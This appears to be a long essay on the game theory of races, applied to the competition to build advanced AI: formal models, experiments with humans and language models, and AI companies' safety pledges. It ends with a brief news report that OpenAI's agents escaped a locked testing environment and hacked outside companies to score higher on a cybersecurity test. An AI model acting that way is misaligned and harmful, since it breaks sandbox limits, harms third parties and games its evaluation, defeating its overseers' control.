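The contest also has equilibria that avoid this waste, in which one side stays indefinitely and the other leaves at once. A convention such as "whoever arrived first stays" could settle which side leaves. A player who could visibly commit to staying would win the prize while losing almost nothing, like the driver in Chicken who disables the steering.

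In the model, what a player has already spent is never a reason to continue or to stop, though people in these contests often say they have gone too far to stop. After 80 days, each side has spent 80 that it can't recover, and another day still costs 1 for a 1% chance of winning 100. A player who has spent more than the prize is worth may have made the right choice every day but met an equally persistent rival.

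In real contests, past spending can matter because it changes what comes next. A rival who has held out for a long time may be rich or stubborn, which is a reason to quit. But a half-built bridge costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so its builder has a reason to continue. Research is more like the bridge, since a laboratory that has spent heavily usually has results it can build on.

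### Multipolar traps

A war of attrition between two sides ends as soon as one gives up, but if there are more than two, the others can carry on. A multipolar trap is competition among several actors that leads them all to an outcome none of them wants and none can escape alone.

The idea owes a lot to Platt, who used "social trap" for any situation in which people or whole societies start down a path that later proves unpleasant or lethal and is hard to leave. He blamed the way people respond to what benefits them personally and soon, while the harm comes later or falls on the group. He also used "invisible fist", in contrast to Adam Smith's invisible hand, for competition that reinforces itself instead of settling down. As people switch from trains to cars, for example, the train service gets worse and more people switch, until everyone is stuck in traffic and would rather have the railway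 back.

The term "multipolar trap" spread through Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander described competitors who can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value. Those who make the sacrifice displace those who refuse. The survivors end up no further ahead of one another than before, and all of them have lost what they valued.

Suppose ten craftsmen each spend 5 per item on protecting themselves from injury, and charge a price that just covers their costs. One stops spending the 5 and cuts his price by 4. The others have to do the same or lose their customers, and competition then brings the price down by the remaining 1. The craftsmen now earn what they did before, but their work is more dangerous. Their customers pay 5 less per item, so whether the outcome is bad overall depends on whose interests we count.

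Alexander's examples included overused commons, which work differently from the craftsmen's problem. Herdsmen on a shared pasture harm one another by using up the grass, but one who keeps a small herd earns less and can still stay in business. The craftsmen share no such resource, and one who insists on safety loses every customer. Competition can therefore eliminate good behavior even if most competitors would accept a lower income to keep it.

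A multipolar trap also differs from a commitment race, because the craftsmen haven't bound themselves to anything. They are in an equilibrium lock-in, where any of them could bring back the safety measures tomorrow, but whoever did so alone would be at a disadvantage against the others.

### What stops most races

Most workplaces aren't deadly and most firms don't sell poisonous products, so something usually stops the race. Otherwise, by this reasoning, competition would ruin almost everything.

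One way to restrain such a contest is a law that makes every craftsman pay for safety, which removes the advantage of skipping it. All ten could sensibly vote for this law even though none could afford to follow it alone. Platt complained that Garrett Hardin had made his herdsmen "a good deal more stupid than they actually were". Real communities set up commissions to sell hunting licences, limit catches and close the season, often with the hunters' support.

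Repeated dealings can also restrain competitors without a government, as they can in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage a commons well. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the conditions that favor this: small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor members, and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

Finally, the gain from going further is often limited. Workers avoid a workshop that injures too many people, and passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. Alexander acknowledged such limits, including physical ones and the need to please customers.

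Annual working hours in industrialized countries fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, despite strong competition throughout. These figures, which Dasdan cites, count against Dasdan's argument that firms are trapped into using higher productivity to produce more instead of giving workers more leisure. But the decline has nearly stopped since the 1970s, so the competitive pressure seems real. One study Dasdan cites attributes most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to labor regulations that unions pushed for, which suggests that law can offset that pressure.

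All these brakes could fail in a race that happens only once and gives the winner an enormous advantage, if no one has authority over all the competitors. Some researchers think the race to build advanced AI is like this.

### A model of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of the AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

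A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If µ is small, even a weak team can win by taking more risk.

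Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s and one lowers its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a working rival AI is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

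s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and so face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A small cut in safety improves a team's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens only one time in five when there are five teams.

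The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only its own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the danger because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak, which can lead to disaster if it wins. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team chooses its safety level, s, based on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Losing gives it s(1 − e). The second team will therefore try to overtake if s is above Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead has to take large risks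 to keep it. Extra teams make this worse because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability.

However, more teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when µ and e are both low.

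The finding about public information depends heavily on the rule that the top score always wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied a race between two competitors in which a small lead improves the odds without guaranteeing victory. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut more corners. Public information was more dangerous than private information only when small leads nearly decided the race. Progress in AI research is hard to predict, so a small lead may not be decisive, which weakens the case for keeping capabilities secret.

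Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race became more dangerous when the loser's precautions mattered too, partly because teams that are behind take more risks and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions.

### What more firms do to speed and safety

The teams in these models can't drop out, and they choose only how careful to be. A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models speed as well. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

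They find that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that each lab races harder as labs are added, provided that the extra labs don't change the total danger at a given level of research. Real entrants often bring new money, so adding a firm may have a different effect from splitting an existing one. Rivals set their course once in both models, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) they can respond to one another over time.

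Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing although even the winner can expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms are racing to build AGI. Building it safely is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firm, a catastrophe costs each firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whichever firm wins. The winner expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and the loser expects −60. A firm with an even chance of winning therefore expects −40, and dropping out alone would lower that to −60. If both firms stopped, each would get 0. With these numbers, a firm would want to stop if it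 were certain its rival would, because racing alone would earn it −20.

When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources also increase the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is above the critical number, but reduce it if the number is below, because firms that expect to gain from AGI then have reason to spend more on making it safe. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms.

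Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. But a smaller industry might be harder to govern. Platt thought it easier to set up an authority over many competitors than over two or three, because a large group can more easily resist the special pleading of one powerful member.

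## Which game the AI race is

Whether the competitors in the race to build advanced AI could agree to slow down depends on what each would do if it expected the others to keep the agreement. In a Stag Hunt, each would keep it too, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would cheat. Writers on AI disagree about which game the race resembles. Much of their disagreement is about a few quantities, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing the race.

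### The case for a Prisoner's Dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the pessimistic case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner argued that once the American and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also realise that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would want to break out of any treaty and would fear that the other was about to. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash added that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas for those who fear superintelligence, building it and using it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, quotes both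 arguments to answer them.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, models two countries that each develop AGI either carefully or at an accelerated pace. One is certain to get there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. A country with a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c.

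For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone brings a gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| One country's expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | 60 | 60 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 66 | 56 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 40 |
| **Only its rival accelerates** | 34 | 24 |

When c is 10, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever its rival does, but when both accelerate, each ends up with 50 instead of 60. When c is 20, each country does best by matching the other, as in a Stag Hunt. So despite their title, Abraham and colleagues leave open which game the countries are playing.

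They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. With c at 20 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, a country would accelerate while its rival stayed careful if doing so raised its earnings by more than about 0.44 a round. Faster developers usually have better products to sell, so commercial profits could turn the Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

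### A threshold for restraint

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a simpler model to make the opposite case. Each side either builds superintelligence or pauses, and if both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI takes W from the loser. With probability p the winner loses control, and both sides lose D. A side that builds while its rival pauses is sure to win, so it can expect (1 − p)W − pD. Mutual restraint is stable when this is below 0, which means

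p > W/(W + D)

If doom is only as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. In the table, W is 10, D is 90, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build.

| One side's expected payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds alone** | 5 | −10 |
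| **Both build** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Only its rival builds** | −14 | −26 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the chance of doom is 5% and a Stag Hunt if it is 20%. The post points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance at 10% or more. If they think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should see an agreement as possible.

The loss from being beaten doesn't appear in the threshold, because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause faces no risk of losing the race. Fear of defeat alone, however strong, therefore can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

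The worse defeat would be, the more the countries need to trust each other. At a 20% risk, pausing is the better bet if the rival is more than 44% likely to pause too. If defeat were three times as bad as victory is good, that figure would rise to 62%. It also rises as the risk falls towards the threshold. With the original payoffs and an 11% risk, a country would have to be 90% sure that its rival would pause. An agreement could then hold once both sides trusted it, but few governments would be confident enough to pause first.

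### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Both models assume that the two sides agree about the risk. Suppose instead that American leaders put it at 20% and Chinese leaders at 5%, with the payoffs in the table. China would build regardless of what the United States did. The United States, knowing this, would build as well, since its payoff would be −18 rather than −26. One confident government is enough to start the race, and even a mistaken belief that the other government is probably confident can start it. If American leaders thought it 60% likely that Chinese leaders were this confident, they would put the chance of China pausing at 40% at most, which is too low for the United States to pause.

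Each side may also think itself safer than its rival. Suppose both put the risk from their own AI at 5% and the risk from the other's at 35%. Each then expects a payoff of 5 if it builds alone, −16.5 if both build, and −38 if only the other builds. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the average risk is still 20%. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption" and finds it in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have all justified building advanced AI partly by the need to keep less careful people from leading. For companies that think this way, more worry about AI in general could strengthen the case for racing.

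The values of W and D are just as open to dispute. One reader of the Stag Hunt post objected that the leaders who decide may gain far more from winning than their countries do, because superintelligence might let them live almost indefinitely. The post's author replied that this might sway company executives but that most government officials don't think about it. Losing to a rival might also be less bad than the model assumes, because the rival may share many of the loser's values. If winning is worth 10 and losing only -2, and the risk is below about 4%, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause, so they face no dilemma.

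Another assumption may make the race look harder to stop than it is. In the post's model, only the winner's AI can cause doom, so a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that each AI system carries its own independent risk p of destroying both sides. If D is nine times W, then once p exceeds W/D, or about 11%, pausing is the better choice even if the rival builds. The race would then stop even if neither side trusted the other. The real situation is probably between these two cases, because a winner might be able to stop the loser from finishing, but only if it won by a wide enough margin.

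### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan, who works in finance, applies the theory of investment to a race to AGI between two countries and reaches a darker conclusion. A firm facing great uncertainty often does well to wait, because it can avoid expensive mistakes. Tan argues that waiting has no such value in this race because, as Dziuda noted about firms, a catastrophe also hurts those who held back. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a country compares racing with waiting. Under conditions Tan calls the suicide region, countries deploy AGI early even though each expects to lose by doing so.

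The Stag Hunt post's table contains the same result. At a 20% risk, a side whose rival is building gains 8 by building too, and it would still gain 8 if doom were a thousand times worse, because the risk is the same whether or not it joins in. But if the rival pauses, ruin can happen only if this side builds, so the severity of doom affects its choice. Tan assumes the rival will build, while the Stag Hunt post allows that it might not. In this model, a mutual race is stable however bad the catastrophe would be, and mutual restraint is also stable if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

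The effect of a serious accident depends on which game the race is. Tan expects that even a disaster short of ruin would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the Stag Hunt post's model, a disaster that raised both sides' estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% would make an agreement stable, though the two sides would still have to reach one.

Tan proposes leaving more for the country that comes second, or making developers bear more of the cost of ruin. In the 20% column of the table, a charge of more than 8 for building would make pausing the better choice even against a rival who builds. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so developers would have to pay the charge earlier, perhaps as compulsory insurance. In a race between countries, someone would also need the power to impose the charge.

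### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between states that may differ in strength. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes all. Every state loses C in a catastrophe. Pausing only slows a state down, so one state still wins in the end.

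With the paper's low setting for uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while an equally matched rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Stable outcomes between equals |
|---|---|
| **Below 1.6** | Both race |
| **From 1.6 to 8.9** | Both race, or both pause |
| **Above 8.9** | Both pause |

When one state has a large lead, it can end up pausing while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Trust doesn't help, because the laggard races even though it knows the leader will pause. Halving the winner's advantage would make the laggard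 pause too.

That gives the leader a reason to promise the laggard a share of the gains, if it can make the promise credible. The winner's advantage may also be smaller than racers believe. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the point where a pause would serve their interests. They cite warnings from experts, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These show that more people are worried, but the model depends on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, and a poll of American voters is weak evidence of that.

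### Firms that can watch each other

In the games described so far, each side has to choose in advance or stick to one course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment.

Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety. After that, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger may grow as the gap between capability and safety widens. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms discount future profits at rate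 r.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which here means advancing together at speed g. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

Pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

The effective hazard λ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual danger, which may grow. Fudenberg and Koh found that the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

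| Effective hazard | Which course is stable |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Only racing |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Only pacing |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and a hazard below that won't deter them. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If this firm slows down, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α without getting its rival to slow down, so it will do this only if the hazard is higher still.

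In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. But racing is also stable, because the effective hazard falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

Suppose one firm has a small lead of 0.1 and is level with safety. It can slow to the speed of safety and let its rival catch up. This is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces too and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing, compared with 0.345 from racing at once. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace. This requires far less trust than the one-shot models do, because the leader can start racing again as soon as its rival fails to cooperate. With a lead of 0.3, waiting would take so long that the leader would do better to race even if it were certain that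 its rival would pace.

Pacing can also fail if it starts too late. Firms whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing, because they would have to pause for a long time and would remain in danger throughout.

Between the cutoffs, each firm can enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if the other departs from the agreed speed. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival who races. Patience and faster safety research also help. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 would then rule out a permanent race, whereas with safety advancing at 0.5 it would rule out pacing.

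In the model, firms that start level never face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, both earn more by racing than by pacing, so neither regrets the race. But the model counts only the firms' own lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so people outside the firms might regret the race very much. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier to sustain. An agreement among firms that don't care about it would not slow them down, and only outside pressure or a law could.

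This analysis assumes only two companies, both of which know exactly how far safety has come. Real companies disagree about which safety methods work, so one could believe it was pacing while another saw it as racing. The paper also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, but it may depend on their spending and on access to their latest models.

### Hidden models

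AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys them, and that only deployed capabilities earn profits and create danger. A firm can therefore race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever deployed capabilities are ahead of safety, and everything else is as in the example. An agreement to pace is worth 0.40 if both firms keep it. The table shows what a firm can get by secretly breaking it.

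| Time until the rival finds out | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.345 |
| **0.3** | 0.382 |
| **0.61** | 0.400 |
| **1** | 0.410 |

Pacing is stable only if the delay is 0.61 or less. In that time, a firm that races against a pacing rival multiplies its profits by about two and a half. If the delay is longer, the racing firm has a lead it can keep by the time its rival responds. The delay makes no difference when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where firms race anyway, or above the upper one, where the danger alone keeps them from racing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

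In the older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, public information makes disaster more likely, because teams that learn they have a narrow lead cut corners on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn both where they stand and whether their rival has broken the agreement, early enough to respond.

Real companies would learn both whether their rivals had kept to an agreed limit and how close the companies were to one another, which is a reason to separate the two where possible. An inspector could report whether each company had complied without publishing the gaps between them. That would be harder if the limit were a level of capability, since any company known to be at the limit would have revealed its position.

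### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan tried to quantify why labs race, using a model in which each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps to it. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

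Labs have two reasons to go faster than the common rule would allow. Each wants to beat the others to the commercial prize, and each counts only part of the danger it adds because they all share the harm from a catastrophe. Gan removed these motives one at a time, in both orders. When racing carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closed over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closed less of the gap, and the average over both orders was 65%. When racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average was 44%.

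The main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the contest's strength so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest in the model would produce that much spending.

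In Gan's model, AI labs are in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each would do better by going faster than the common rule allows. If one lab follows the rule alone, the others slow down only part of the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can escape the dilemma because they can respond to a rival's move. Which model fits better depends partly on how quickly a real company could detect that a rival had sped up and respond.

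Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, labs would slow to the common pace on their own, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In practice, labs would keep some of their work private, and what they published would also help foreign competitors.

### People in a small race

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the heads of two rival technology companies, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth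 £2.

The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of this, depending on the version of the game, and one who chose it half the time had half that risk. In the 90% version, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would get 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would average about 99, so even at high risk players had a strong temptation to get half a step ahead.

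After the first round, players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions in the 10% version and 56% in each of the others. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no good evidence for either prediction. They added the 10% version later and recruited a rather different group for it. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version, so the higher rate of Unsafe choices may not be due to the lower risk.

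The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's next move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had chosen it. This fits a race in which people match their rivals, but it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because the two players shared the same history.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with somewhat higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was borderline significant in one version of the analysis and not statistically significant in another. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind was associated with lower estimated odds of choosing it again.

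The experiment also leaves out the shared catastrophe that is central to the dispute about payoffs. A setback hurt only the winner, and the loser kept their earnings, so players had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that it might help the rival win. If each player could have lost everything through the other's accident, they might have been more cautious or concluded, as Tan's countries do, that caution was pointless.

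### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against itself. The table shows how often some of them chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
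| **Humans** | 56% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of both humans and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, while two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. The models also responded differently to falling behind.

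Instructions could outweigh all of this. When Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, the share of Unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and the most risk-loving. A company that asked such a model for advice in a race might get back whatever attitude to risk it had written into the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, five of which belong to their makers' smaller and cheaper lines. The comparison covers only particular models under particular prompts, with 30 races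 each, so it is a poor guide to how AI in general would handle a race.

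## How far promises bind in the AI race

Since 2018, AI companies have promised to slow down, stop, or help a rival if the race became too dangerous. Schelling's account of commitment suggests asking whether the company can undo its promise, whether outsiders can see if it is keeping it, whether the promise depends on what rivals do, and who would penalize the company for breaking it.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

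OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that don't mind which of them wins take no risks, so a promise like this would make the race much safer if companies could rely on it.

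Rivals have little reason to rely on the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so it can always answer that a rival is too far from AGI or too careless. It can also rewrite the charter, and the clause gives the rival no obvious right to sue. In September 2026, the media scholar Dave Karpf thought that Anthropic was winning the race (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman praised commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

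### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more specific. It sorted AI systems into levels by how much harm they could do and listed precautions for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before the precautions for that level were in place.

Later versions widened the exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version also let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the US government to act. In February 2026, it dropped the general promise to pause. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders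 thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't have helped anyone.

Anthropic published each change to the policy, so outsiders could see the promise weaken, but they couldn't prevent it. The company's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up. Any harm to the company's reputation didn't seem to deter investors. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

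Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made a case for letting companies revise such policies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He thought critics should worry less about vague wording and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. This is a good defense of changing a danger threshold that turns out to be in the wrong place, but a weaker defense of dropping the pause, since a promise to stop matters only when stopping has become inconvenient. A rival deciding whether to slow down also can't count on a promise that its maker describes as exploratory.

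In 2026 Anthropic made another pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. In June the technology blog Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. The blog repeats the charge in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### Matching a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition to its Preparedness Framework, which lists its safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

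Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's score 8. If a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 3, OpenAI may lower its own to any score above 3, as long as it judges the added risk to be small. If every other company had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. The clause doesn't work as a threat either. Threatening to lower safeguards in response deters a rival only if doing so would hurt that rival, and OpenAI promises to lower them only where this would do little harm.

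The requirement to announce any adjustment is worth more, because rivals and governments would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, and they could respond.

### What the Seoul signatories did

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the limits it had set.

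METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six. Also in March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a full report on the model's safety. About sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this.

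This record covers only the easy part of the promise. Outsiders can count published documents, but they can't tell whether a company has built something it promised not to build, because each company sets its own threshold and judges its own models against it. The signatories also didn't agree on any penalty. Companies that published late faced some bad press, about as much as those that never published.

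### The calls for pacing in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

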